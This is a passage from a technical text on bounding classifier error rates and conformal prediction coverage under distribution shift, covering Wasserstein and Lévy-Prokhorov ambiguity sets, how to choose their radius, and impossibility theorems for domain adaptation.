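A coupling of P and Q is a way of pairing their examples. Formally, it is a joint distribution of two examples, Z and Z′, in which Z on its own follows P and Z′ on its own follows Q. The new scanner suggests an obvious coupling, which pairs each digit with its brighter copy. Pairing digits at random would also be a coupling, but a more wasteful one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between paired examples that any coupling achieves:

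$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\text{couplings}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[d(Z,Z')\big].$$

The developer's choice of d matters a great deal. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number ranges from 0 to 1, raising them all by 0.01 moves the photograph a Euclidean distance of 3.9, about as far as turning five black pixels white. If d is instead the largest change in any single number, the first change has size 0.01 and the second has size 1. For text, if d is the number of altered words, a typing error and a deleted "not" both have size 1, although only the deletion reverses the meaning. A good choice of d makes the expected shift small while keeping correctly classified examples far from misclassified ones.

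### The margin bound

If a quantity changes by at most k per unit of distance, its averages under P and Q differ by at most kW. This bound does not apply to an error indicator, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a classifier is right on every source image, but each image is only 0.001 away from one that it gets wrong. A Wasserstein distance of 0.001 is then enough to raise the error rate from 0 to 100%. A useful bound must therefore depend on how close correctly classified inputs are to misclassified ones, as well as on the source error rate and W.

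Let D be the distance from a labelled example to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong, with D = 0 if the classifier is already wrong. Then for any r > 0,

$$\text{err}_Q\ \le\ \Pr_P(D\le r)+\frac{W(P,Q)}{r}.$$

To prove this, take the coupling with the smallest average distance. If the classifier is wrong on Z′, then either Z is within r of Z′, so that D ≤ r, or the two are more than r apart. The first case has probability at most Pr_P(D ≤ r). The second has probability at most W/r, because otherwise those pairs alone would push the average distance above W. (This last step is Markov's inequality.)

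For example, suppose an image classifier is wrong on 2% of source images, and the share of source images within distance r of a mistake grows by 4 percentage points per unit of r. If W is 0.01, the bound is 4% + 2% = 6% at r = 0.5 and 7% at both r = 0.25 and r = 1. A smaller r increases the second term, while a larger r counts more correct answers as mistakes.

The true worst case is somewhat lower. An opponent with a total budget of 0.01 would move the images closest to a mistake first, and the budget would run out at a distance of 0.71, after turning 2.8% of the images into mistakes. The worst error rate is therefore 4.8%. We can reach this figure by replacing the error indicator with a ramp that falls steadily from 1 at D = 0 to 0 at D = r. The ramp is never below the error indicator, and it changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so

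$$\text{err}_Q\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\,1-D/r)\big]+\frac{W(P,Q)}{r}.$$

With r = 0.71, this gives 4.8%. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) also uses a ramp to bound errors under a Wasserstein shift, but its ramp depends on a margin computed from the model's outputs rather than on the distance D.

If r is fixed in advance, the developer can estimate Pr_P(D ≤ r) by counting. If 80 of 2,000 labelled images are within 0.5 of a mistake, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 4.8%, and the margin bound becomes 6.8%. Computing D is usually infeasible for a large neural network, because it requires finding the nearest mistake. However, a proven lower limit on D is enough, because using it in place of D can only make the count too high.

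### When no example moves far

Now suppose that some coupling moves no example by more than ε. The smallest such ε is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The second term of the margin bound then disappears:

$$\text{err}_Q\ \le\ \Pr_P(D\le\varepsilon).$$

This bound is also the exact worst case, reached by moving every example within ε of a mistake to that mistake. The right-hand side is the share of examples that the classifier would get wrong after some change of size at most ε. Researchers who study robustness to small perturbations call this share the robust error rate, so certifying a classifier over this ambiguity set is the same task as certifying its ordinary robustness. In the example, with ε = 0.5, the bound is 4%.

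The same connection holds for prediction sets. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, guarantee coverage when each input may move anywhere within a ball around its original position and keeps its label. They need to know how much a score can change within the ball, which they find by randomised smoothing. This replaces the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with its average over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a smoothed score of a can rise to at most

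$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(a)+r/\sigma\big)$$

when the input moves by r, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A smoothed score of 0.5, for instance, can rise to at most 0.69 if the input moves by half of σ. This holds for any model. Earlier work used only the average score over the noisy copies, while Zargarbashi and colleagues use the scores' whole distribution, which gives tighter limits and smaller sets.

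If each score moves by at most ε between P and Q, a training-conditional guarantee is easy to obtain. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take a threshold t with such a guarantee under P and add ε to it. Whenever a score under P is at most t, the corresponding score under Q is at most t + ε, so coverage at t + ε under Q is at least as high as coverage at t under P. The shift therefore requires no extra calibration data. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, 29 examples are enough for a finite threshold, whatever ε is.

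A Wasserstein set around the calibration sample can also allow for sampling error, but its radius depends on the lowest density of the scores anywhere in their range, which is rarely known. The usual conformal correction doesn't require this density, so it is the safer choice.

### What happens to the labels

P and Q are distributions of inputs together with labels, so d must also assign a distance to changing a label. The examples above made that distance infinite and assumed that an image keeps its correct label when it moves. This is plausible for a slightly brighter photograph, but not for a request that loses the word "not". This assumption also differs from covariate shift. Assuming covariate shift does not help with the brightened digits, because P and Q do not overlap, but assuming that each digit keeps its label does.

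If two examples that differ only in their label are a finite distance c apart, then every example is within c of a misclassified one, because changing the label of a correctly classified example makes the classifier wrong. The margin bound is then useful only for r below c. It can also overstate the effect of label changes. If c = 1 and r = 0.5, changing 1% of the labels adds 0.01 to W and two percentage points to the bound, but it can't raise the error rate by more than one point.

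### Small moves for most examples, any move for a few

The ∞-Wasserstein distance has the opposite problem. If one image in a million changes completely, the largest move is huge, even though the error rate can hardly change. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use ambiguity sets that treat small and large moves separately. A Lévy-Prokhorov (LP) set has two parameters, ε and ρ. It contains Q if some coupling moves all but a fraction ρ of the examples by at most ε:

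$$\min_{\text{couplings}}\Pr\big(d(Z,Z')>\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ \rho.$$

The remaining fraction can move anywhere and change its labels. If ε = 0, this is a total variation set of radius ρ, and if ρ = 0, it limits the largest move to ε. By the same reasoning as before,

$$\text{err}_Q\ \le\ \Pr_P(D\le\varepsilon)+\rho.$$

The margin bound is a special case, because if the Wasserstein distance is W, Q lies in the Lévy-Prokhorov set with ε = r and ρ = W/r.

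For the filter, ε could allow for small changes in wording, and ρ = 1% could allow for the requests in a new language. But LP sets handle the rise in technical requests badly. If technical requests are more than ε away from ordinary ones, 25% of the traffic has to move farther than ε, and the bound is no better than the 26% from total variation. LP sets are suited to changes in the examples themselves, not to changes in how often each kind occurs. As with f-divergence sets, a developer who can estimate the new mix could first weight the validation data to match it.

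### The worst-case threshold

For prediction sets, Aolaritei and colleagues reduce the problem to the scores. If a score changes by at most k per unit of distance, all but a fraction ρ of the scores move by at most kε. Take any threshold t. A source score at or below t has a partner under Q at or below t + kε, unless the pair belongs to that fraction. So

$$\Pr_Q(S\le t+k\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Pr_P(S\le t)-\rho.$$

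To make the right-hand side at least 1 − α, let t be the (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the source scores. The robust threshold is then

$$\text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha+\rho}(P)+k\varepsilon.$$

The small moves raise the threshold itself, while the large ones raise the quantile level the developer uses to set it. No lower threshold works for every distribution of scores under the same two limits. In the worst case, all the scores rise by kε, and then a fraction ρ of them move from just below the threshold to just above it. When ρ reaches α, the threshold is infinite, as it was for the aircraft monitor based on total variation.

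With n calibration examples, the method uses the corresponding sample quantile, and its marginal coverage is at least

$$\frac{\lceil n(1-\alpha+\rho)\rceil}{n+1}-\rho.$$

For n = 1,000, α = 10% and ρ = 2.5%, the developer takes the 925th smallest score and adds kε. Coverage is then at least 89.9%, and a slightly higher quantile level raises this bound to 90%.

The constant k is a weak point because it has to hold even where the score function is steepest. For a deep network, that part may be extremely steep and far from any real data. *CalPro* (2026), a paper on protein structure prediction, calls coverage guarantees that combine such a constant with a Wasserstein distance vacuous for deep networks.

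### MNIST, ImageNet and wildlife cameras

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method with a coverage target of 90%, using the negative logarithm of the model's probability for a label as the score. On MNIST and ImageNet, they added random noise of up to u standard deviations to every pixel value and replaced a fraction p of the test labels with neighbouring ones. The settings ranged from u = 0.25 with p = 1% to u = 1 with p = 5%. They compared three methods over 30 random splits.

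Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew. The LP method and the chi-squared method of Cauchois and colleagues both kept coverage at the target. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the LP sets were much smaller on MNIST.

The experimenters set ρ = p, which follows from the theory, and ε = u. Estimating k from data gave a result too loose to be useful, so they used k = 2, which they found was enough for valid coverage in every setting. Because they chose k this way, the experiment shows that the form of the correction suits this kind of shift, but the theorem does not guarantee the coverage they observed. At u = 1, the correction adds 2 to the threshold, so the sets include labels with probabilities up to 7.4 times lower than the previous cutoff.

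The experimenters tuned the chi-squared method's radius separately for each setting, because the design of the shift didn't imply a value. Tuning gave the method an advantage, but its coverage was so sensitive to the radius that they found it hard to pick one that gave small sets. This difficulty may explain some of the difference on MNIST.

The third dataset consisted of wildlife-camera photographs, as in Wang and Goel's test. The calibration photographs came from the same cameras as the training data, and the test photographs came from other cameras. Nobody had designed this shift, so there was no obvious choice of ε or ρ. The experimenters tried a grid of values, with ε up to 2 and ρ up to 2%, and found a curve of pairs that gave 90% coverage. The best pair gave prediction sets containing about seven of the 182 classes. This shows that suitable parameters exist, but finding them required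 labels from the new cameras, so it doesn't show that a developer could have found them before deployment.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use LP sets to plan the movements of a vehicle or robot among other moving agents. They train a generative model to produce synthetic trajectories for observed conditions such as traffic density, and calibrate on these trajectories. The LP set only has to cover the difference between synthetic and real trajectories, which should be smaller than the difference between old and new traffic. In a simulator, their plans led to fewer safety violations than plans calibrated on a single fixed dataset.

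### Using the distance to train a model

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use a Wasserstein bound for a different purpose. They study regression, where the score is the absolute error of a prediction. Their coverage gap is the difference, in either direction, between a threshold's coverage under P and under Q. If the source scores have a density of at most L, then

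$$\text{coverage gap}\ \le\ \sqrt{2L\,W(P_S,Q_S)},$$

where P_S and Q_S are the distributions of scores. The reason is the same as in the image example. With a density of L near the threshold, moving a fraction g of the scores across it costs at least g²/(2L), so a budget of W limits g to √(2LW).

The square root makes the bound large even for small distances. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a Wasserstein distance of 0.005 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. The paper gives an example with two shifts of such scores. The first changes only the top tenth of the distribution and has a total variation of 0.05 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.0025. The second has a smaller total variation, 0.04, but a much larger Wasserstein distance, 0.038. The largest gap at any threshold equals the total variation, 5 points for the first shift and 4 for the second, while the Wasserstein bounds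 are 7 and 28 points. The average gap over all thresholds equals the Wasserstein distance, 0.25 points for the first shift and 3.8 for the second. Total variation gives the tighter guarantee here, but the Wasserstein distance is the better guide to the average gap. It also had the strongest rank correlation with the average gap on five of the paper's six datasets.

To separate the effects of changed inputs and changed labels, Xu and colleagues introduce an intermediate distribution of scores, M, with inputs from Q but outcomes that follow the old relation under P. By the triangle inequality,

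$$W(P_S,Q_S)\ \le\ W(P_S,M)+W(M,Q_S).$$

The first term comes from the change in inputs, and importance weighting removes it if the weights are correct. Weighting again requires the overlap assumption, so it would not work for the brightened digits. The second term comes from the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. To reduce it, they train the model to minimise its usual prediction loss plus β times the Wasserstein distance between the weighted calibration scores and the scores from each of several labelled sources. β controls how much accuracy the model loses to make the scores more alike.

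They tested the method on the airfoil data, three sets of traffic speeds and two sets of influenza records. Each dataset contained three to ten sources, such as road segments or regions, and the target data were a random mixture of them. For target miss rates from 10% to 90%, the average coverage gap was 3.2 percentage points. The prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method that covers every possible mixture.

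In that comparison, the worst-case method kept coverage at or above the target and the new method did not, so their guarantees were unequal. When Xu and colleagues compared the two at a level that both could guarantee, the new method's sets were 27% smaller on average. They were hardly any smaller on the Seattle traffic data and were larger on the airfoil data. Weighting can also increase the distance between the scores instead of reducing it. This happened on the Seattle data because the change in inputs had been partly cancelling the change in outcomes.

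The square-root bound is a training target, not a certificate, because calculating it for a deployed model would require L and the scores under Q, and those scores require labels from Q. The finite-sample version also adds constants of unknown size. The guarantee used in the comparison at equal levels comes from a separate argument that if Q is a mixture of the labelled sources, the coverage gap on Q is at most the largest gap on any one source. This guarantee still requires correct weights and does not cover a target that is not such a mixture.

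### Coverage for individual inputs

Even a small overall gap can hide large ones on individual inputs. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, therefore look at the coverage gap for each input x and average its absolute value over Q. They bound this average by

$$\sqrt{2\kappa L}\,\Big(\eta\,W(P,Q)+\tfrac14\Big),$$

where κ limits how fast the score changes with the outcome, L now limits the density of the scores at every input, and η relates the shift in outcomes at each input to the overall distance W(P, Q).

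Because of the ¼, this bound is not zero even when P and Q are identical. With κ = L = 1, it still allows an average gap of 35 percentage points. The ¼ comes from an unnecessary step, replacing √a with the upper bound a + ¼. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so under the same assumptions the gap is at most √(2κLηW), which falls to zero with W. However, η may still not exist if the optimal coupling moves every input, as it does for the brightened digits.

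The bound again motivates a training method, which learns two reversible transformations, one for inputs and one for outcomes, that make data from several sources resemble the calibration data. The method transforms each new input, computes a prediction set as if the input had come from P, and transforms the set back. Experiments on nine regression datasets measured the largest deviation from a 90% target on any slice containing at least a tenth of the test inputs. The method had the smallest deviation of the six compared, but it was not zero. The underlying conformal method deviated from the target even without a shift, because finite data can only approximate the right threshold for each input.

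## Where the size of the ambiguity set comes from

Worst-case bounds hold for every distribution within ρ of P, but the validation labels do not determine how large ρ should be. For the filter, a chi-squared radius of 0.01 gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the error rate, a radius of 0.1 gives 5.2%, and 1 gives 13%. The true error rate in deployment is 3.7%, so the 2.6% bound is false. A developer can justify a radius by measuring past shifts, knowing what causes the shift, or comparing deployed inputs with validation inputs.

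### Past shifts

If a service has been through many changes, the developer can measure how far each one moved the data and assume that the next will move it no farther. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) makes this precise with the ranking argument from conformal prediction. Suppose K customers have already adopted the filter. For each one, the developer computes the distance between the customer's actual traffic and the distribution the developer would have predicted. If the next customer is exchangeable with the earlier ones, its distance is at most the largest of the K earlier distances with probability at least K/(K + 1). Confidence of 95% therefore requires 19 earlier customers, each with enough labelled data to measure a distance. The remaining 5% adds to any failure probability the bound already has.

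Exchangeability is plausible for customers who arrive in no particular order but less so for successive months, where a steady trend would make the next month the most extreme so far. Guo warns that a chronological sequence does not justify the guarantee. In experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios, calibrated sets could improve reliability but did not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions.

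Many Wasserstein radii are calculated by bounding the distance between a sample and the distribution that produced it. For data with m variables, where m is more than 2, this radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/m) as the sample size n grows. The radius covers only sampling error, so it approaches zero with enough validation data, no matter how much the deployment data differ from the validation data.

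A developer who has labels from 19 past customers may not need a radius. They can run the current classifier on each customer's data and find the highest error rate. Apart from sampling error, there is a 95% probability that the next customer's error rate will be no higher than that. A radius is more useful when the same ambiguity set has to be used for many classifiers.

*Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) takes several labelled source datasets and assumes that the target lies within an f-divergence ρ of some mixture of them. The radius ρ then has to cover only what no mixture can reproduce, but the user still has to choose it in advance.

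### Variation within the validation data

Most developers have far fewer than 19 past shifts to measure. Cauchois and colleagues therefore look for plausible shifts inside a single validation set. If the inputs already vary along some direction, they argue, future inputs may well concentrate at one end of it. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Represent each input as a list of numbers and pick a random direction in that space.
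2. Consider every slab, meaning the inputs whose position along the direction lies between two limits, that contains at least a fraction δ of the validation data. Find the slab where the prediction sets have the lowest coverage.
3. Repeat this for many directions. One experiment used 5,000.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that gives coverage of at least 1 − α in the worst slab for most directions, such as 95% of them.
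5. Set ρ to the largest radius whose worst-case quantile does not exceed this threshold.

The radius is thus derived from the threshold rather than from a separate measurement of the shift. It is useful because the same threshold also protects against other shifts of that size, including changes in the labels. A faster version searches only one direction. It uses linear regression on half the validation data to find the direction along which the scores rise most, and uses the other half to set the threshold.

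Restricting P to a region of probability δ makes the inputs there 1/δ times as common, so δ = 1/3, the value in that experiment, allows for inputs becoming at most three times as common. Suppose one direction separates technical requests from ordinary ones. The worst third of the filter's validation traffic then contains all the technical requests. They make up 15% of that third, and the filter's error rate on it is 2.35%. In deployment, technical requests became six times as common and the error rate was 3.7%. To anticipate this, the developer would have needed to choose δ = 1/6, which amounts to knowing that B = 6.

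The experiment with 5,000 directions used simulated data with ten input variables and shifted the mean of one by two standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence between the old and new inputs was about 54, whereas restricting P to a third of the data produces a divergence of at most 2. The robust sets still kept their coverage for a fairly wide range of errors in the underlying model. This is possible because the scores can shift much less than the inputs.

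### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A more realistic test used data that nobody had shifted on purpose. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for ImageNet, carefully following the original procedures. Published classifiers were still less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11 on ImageNet, and their error rates rose by 50–100%.

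Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on 70% of each original dataset and calibrated on the other 30%. They measured coverage on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images, over 20 random splits. Standard conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%.

The experiments compared this baseline with three ways of choosing a chi-squared radius: random directions, the regression version, and a variant that finds the direction by separating high scores from low ones. All three consistently gave higher coverage than the baseline without substantially larger prediction sets. Their coverage was similar, although each assumes a structure that the new test sets probably do not have.

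The baseline results also give a minimum for the radius these shifts required. By the two-coin argument, a fall in coverage from 95% to 88% implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.10, and a fall from 90% to 80% implies at least 0.11. So even a careful attempt to repeat the original data collection produced a shift at least ten times the radius of 0.01 that Cauchois and colleagues used in their regression experiments. If the filter's developer used 0.11 as the radius, the bound would be 5.4%. The filter's shift has a divergence of 1.32, well outside that radius, so the bound exceeds the true error rate of 3.7% only because the shift is far from the most harmful of its size.

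Cauchois and colleagues call their method of estimating the shift "well-motivated, but still heuristic". Future data may vary in different directions, or by a different amount, from the validation data. The search also changes only the inputs, so it provides no evidence about future changes in the labels. The regression version comes with a proof that it finds the worst direction, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the same direction is worst at every threshold. Cauchois and colleagues say the most glaring question they leave open is what level of robustness is right.

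### A known mechanism

Sometimes the developer knows enough about the cause of a shift to derive a radius from it. If a new customer will supply at most 5% of the filter's traffic and the rest will still follow P, the total variation distance from P is at most 0.05, so the error rate is at most 6.45%, whatever the customer sends. A limit on how much a new scanner can change each pixel gives the radius of an ∞-Wasserstein set. Aolaritei and colleagues also set their Lévy-Prokhorov parameters for MNIST and ImageNet this way.

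This approach fails if the mechanism is stronger than expected. Long and colleagues calibrated on clean ImageNet photographs and tested on copies with increasingly severe corruptions. Standard conformal prediction fell short of its target throughout. Methods with a fixed radius did better, but eventually the corruption became too severe for that radius. A larger radius enlarges the prediction sets and can leave no usable threshold. This happened to one method in 34% of trials because its corrections pushed the required quantile level above 100%.

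The mechanism must also account for the whole shift. If existing customers change what they send at the same time as the new customer arrives, the 5% limit no longer holds.

### Unlabelled deployment inputs

Deployed inputs provide direct evidence about the current shift, but only about part of it. For KL, the divergence splits into two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_{XY}\,\|\,P_{XY})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_X\,\|\,P_X)+\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}\!\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_{Y\mid X}\,\|\,P_{Y\mid X})\big].$$

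The developer can estimate the first term from unlabelled inputs, and for the filter it is 0.32 nats. The second term measures the change in the labels, which can't be estimated from unlabelled inputs. The estimate is therefore a lower limit on the radius, but the developer needs an upper limit. If the developer compares only a summary of the inputs, such as their lengths, the estimate of the first term will also tend to be too low, because summarising data cannot increase a divergence.

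Ai and Ren handle the change in inputs by weighting, so their radius has to cover only the change in labels. They suggest setting it from knowledge of the application, estimating an upper bound from a few labelled target examples, or trying a range of values. An estimate that is somewhat too low reduces coverage only slightly. For example, if the target is 90%, the weights are correct and the true radius is 0.01 nats, using half that radius still gives coverage of at least 88.8%. But their theorem defines the true radius as the largest change in label probabilities at essentially any input, and a few labels are not enough to find that maximum. They leave finding a reliable upper bound from a small labelled sample to future work.

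Trying a range of radii shows how much change a conclusion can withstand. After weighting, the filter's error rate is 3.7%. The worst case reaches 5%, which makes mistakes 1.35 times as common, at a radius of only 0.002 nats. Few developers could say whether a change in labelling policy was smaller than 0.002 nats, but they might be able to judge whether it could make mistakes a third more common.

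Ai and Ren also tested their method on two studies of how willing people were to share headlines about COVID-19, calibrating on the original study and testing on a replication with 1,583 participants. Coverage was close to the 80% target for a wide range of radii between 0.005 and 0.04 nats. This is useful evidence about the size of such shifts, but they needed the replication's outcomes to get it.

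Another option is to use the shift in the inputs as an upper limit on the shift in how labels depend on inputs. Jin and colleagues do this when building prediction intervals, having found that the second shift was often smaller than the first in the psychology experiments they analyzed. The developer can then set the radius without target labels, but this relies on the same pattern holding in the new application.

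### Generated data and a radius for the remainder

Rahaman and colleagues' planning system combines several of these sources. It calibrates on data generated for the observed environment and needs a radius, r, only for the remaining mismatch. Generating whole trajectories can be too slow for real-time planning, so the version they tested uses a diffusion model (a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples) to generate the calibration scores directly.

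Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that r cannot be determined without prior knowledge. If they have some data from the current environment, they estimate r directly or derive a bound from the diffusion model's error on held-out data. If they have none, they pool data from the most similar environments they have seen, which again assumes that the next shift will resemble past ones.

The experiments tested the system in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other agents and a target coverage of 90%. The shift grew progressively larger across ten environments, and the agents' average sideways speed identified the current environment. The diffusion model was trained on every second environment, so five were new to it. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, calibrating on one fixed environment led to frequent safety violations, and using generated scores without a radius also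 led to violations. With a radius, the system reached the target coverage in all ten environments and had near-perfect safety.

These results show that the radius r was needed even with data generated for the right environment. They are weaker evidence that a developer could choose r in advance. One version estimated r from test data. The other used a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance as the radius of an ∞-Wasserstein set. The 2-Wasserstein distance measures a kind of average movement, while the ∞-Wasserstein set limits the largest movement. A small average does not guarantee a small maximum, so this version's success in the experiments does not follow from the bound. Four of the five new environments also lay between environments in the training data, where a generative model is most likely to work well.

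### When the bound becomes empty

The divergence from P to its own worst case puts an upper limit on any useful radius. Suppose that the deployed traffic consists only of requests that the filter gets wrong, in the same proportions as under P. If e is the error rate under P, the density ratio is 1/e for these requests and 0 for all others, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln\frac1e,\qquad \chi^2=e\Big(\frac1e-1\Big)^2+(1-e)=\frac1e-1.$$

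For e = 1.45%, these divergences are 4.2 nats and 68. By the two-coin argument, no distribution with an error rate of 100% is closer to P, so the bounds reach 100% at exactly these radii. Replacing e with 5% in the same formulas gives the divergence for traffic that consists only of technical requests.

| Deployed traffic | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | True error rate | KL bound | Chi-squared bound |
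|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% technical | 0.32 | 1.32 | 3.7% | 19% | 15% |
| Technical only | 3.0 | 19 | 10% | 82% | 54% |
| Only requests the filter gets wrong | 4.2 | 68 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bounds stop being useful well before they reach 100%. At a KL divergence of 1.4 nats, or a chi-squared divergence of 16.5, they reach 50%, the error rate of choosing between the two labels by coin toss. With a more accurate classifier, the ambiguity set can be larger before the bound reaches 100%, but not much larger when the distance is KL. With a tenth as many mistakes, the KL bound reaches 100% at 6.5 nats instead of 4.2.

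Any KL radius below 4.2 nats therefore assumes that the filter will classify at least some deployment requests correctly. The validation labels cannot support this assumption because they do not depend on what arrives in deployment. The assumption is reasonable when traffic changes for reasons unrelated to the filter's mistakes, but much less so when someone looks for those mistakes and sends more of whatever gets through.

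## What cannot be guaranteed without labels from deployment

Every bound so far has relied on an assumption about the shift, such as a known density ratio, a limit on that ratio or a limit on the distance between the validation and deployment distributions. Even unlimited validation labels and unlimited unlabelled deployment inputs would not remove the need for such an assumption. The proofs compare situations that produce the same data but have different deployment error rates.

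### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the filter moves to a market where every request is in a language absent from the validation data. As in the earlier example with a smaller share of unseen requests, the available data would be the same if all the filter's answers were correct or if the correct labels were reversed and all its answers were wrong. Any procedure for computing an upper bound on the error rate, even a randomised one, therefore has the same chance of producing each output in both cases. If the bound is valid with 95% probability when every answer is wrong, the procedure must report 100% at least 95% of the time in both cases. A smaller bound would require an assumption that rules out the second case, unless the filter declines to answer such requests.

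Learning a new classifier is slightly easier than certifying an existing one, because tossing a coin for each request gives an error rate of 50% in both worlds. No classifier can guarantee a lower rate, since any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Assuming covariate shift does not rule out either world. No input occurs under both P and Q, so there is no input on which their label probabilities could differ, and the assumption holds in both worlds.

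### Three premises

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined which assumptions would make learning possible. In their setting, a learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It must output a classifier whose error rate under Q is close to the lowest that any classifier in a fixed class H can achieve. They considered three premises:

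1. The inputs are similar. For any two classifiers in H, the region where they disagree has nearly the same probability under P and Q. Let d be the largest difference.
2. One classifier works for both. Some classifier h* in H has low error rates under P and Q. Let λ be the sum of its two error rates.
3. Covariate shift holds.

Earlier work had shown that the first two premises are enough. If h is any classifier in H, its error rate under Q is at most that of h* plus the probability that h and h* disagree. That probability is at most d higher under Q than under P, and under P it is at most the sum of their error rates. Therefore

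$$\text{err}_Q(h)\ \le\ \text{err}_P(h)+d+\lambda.$$

Ben-David and colleagues proved that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either of the first two premises. Their examples use threshold classifiers, which output 1 for numbers below a cut-off and 0 for the rest.

The second premise is needed. Suppose P is uniform over the odd thousandths between 0 and 1 (0.001, 0.003 and so on), all labelled 0, and Q is uniform over the even thousandths. Two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so d is at most 0.002. But the even points could all be labelled 0 or all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds and the learner's data are the same in both cases, so its error rate on Q is at least 50% in one of them. If the even points are labelled 1, no threshold classifier does well on both distributions.

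The following example shows that the first premise is needed. Let the source distribution P be uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and let the target distribution Q be uniform between 0.9 and 1. The best cut-off classifier for P outputs 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it is wrong only above 0.9. If the learner reweights the source data to resemble Q, only inputs above 0.9 count, and the best classifier outputs 1 everywhere. The table shows both classifiers' error rates under Q for two possible sets of target labels.

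| Training method | Target labels are all 1 | Target labels are all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighting | 0% | 100% |

The learner cannot tell these tasks apart, but reweighting is ideal for one and fails badly on the other. In both tasks, some classifier does fairly well on P and perfectly on Q. Here λ is 0.2 or 0.1, and narrowing the intervals can make it arbitrarily small.

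As described, the second task violates covariate shift, because P gives label 1 to inputs above 0.9. The formal proof avoids this by placing the source inputs above 0.9 on odd points and the target inputs on even points. These inputs then don't overlap, so no correct density ratio exists, and the weights match only the probability of each interval. The example therefore shows that weights fitted to coarse features of the inputs can fail, which does not contradict the importance-weighting identity. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every target point a tiny probability under P would restore overlap, but the problem would remain. The correct weights on those points would be enormous, and a sample of realistic size from P would contain none of them.

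The inequality also bounds the error rate of a fixed classifier in H. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d if H is not too flexible, but λ depends on the target labels. A developer who uses this bound has to assume a value for λ.

A better representation of the inputs does not avoid the problem. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) studied representations for which any classifier that is optimal on the source is also optimal on the target. They proved that such a representation must have the same set of possible values on both and allow one classifier to do well on both. These conditions resemble the first two premises. They also compared learned representations with a constant one, which forces the classifier to give every input the same answer. If the learner knows nothing about the target, then for every target outside the source's range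 where its representation beats the constant one, there are many where it does worse.

### Samples as large as the input space

These examples have no overlap, or almost none. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that learning can remain hard even when overlap is strong. Urner's *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013) gives a full proof based on the following construction.

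There are N possible inputs, all equally likely under P. Half have label 0 and half have label 1, in no discernible pattern. Q is uniform over one of the halves, so w is 2 on that half and 0 on the other. The learner knows that all target inputs have the same label, so a single labelled example from Q would reveal it. Without one, the learner gets no useful information until an input drawn from Q also appears in the labelled source sample.

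If there are N possible inputs, repeats are unlikely until the samples contain roughly √N inputs, by the same calculation as in the birthday paradox. Urner proves that a learner cannot guarantee an error rate of at most 15% with 90% confidence if the two samples together contain fewer than about 0.83√N examples. This threshold is about 830,000 examples for a trillion possible inputs, and about 10¹¹⁸ for black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels.

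Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels reduces the number of examples required, but not by enough when there are many variables. Suppose the inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and points with different labels are at least 1/L apart. The minimum number of examples is then about 0.83(L + 1)^(d/2). With L = 9, this is about 83,000 for ten variables and 8.3 billion for twenty.

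Urner also gives an algorithm that needs few source labels if a simple class contains a perfect classifier for the target and no target input is close to that classifier's decision boundary. The algorithm divides the cube into small boxes, discards source examples from boxes that contain no target inputs, and fits a classifier to the rest. The unlabelled target sample has to be large enough to include inputs from nearly every important box. With ten variables, a margin of 0.5, an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula for a sufficient sample size gives about 46 billion unlabelled inputs.

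### Certifying a fixed classifier

The theorem on √N is about learning a classifier, and a developer who already has a good one is in a better position. Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that every classifier's error rate on Q is at most B times its source error rate. This bound requires a known B but no data from Q. It is useless in Urner's construction because the source labels follow no pattern, so no learner could have reached a low source error rate.

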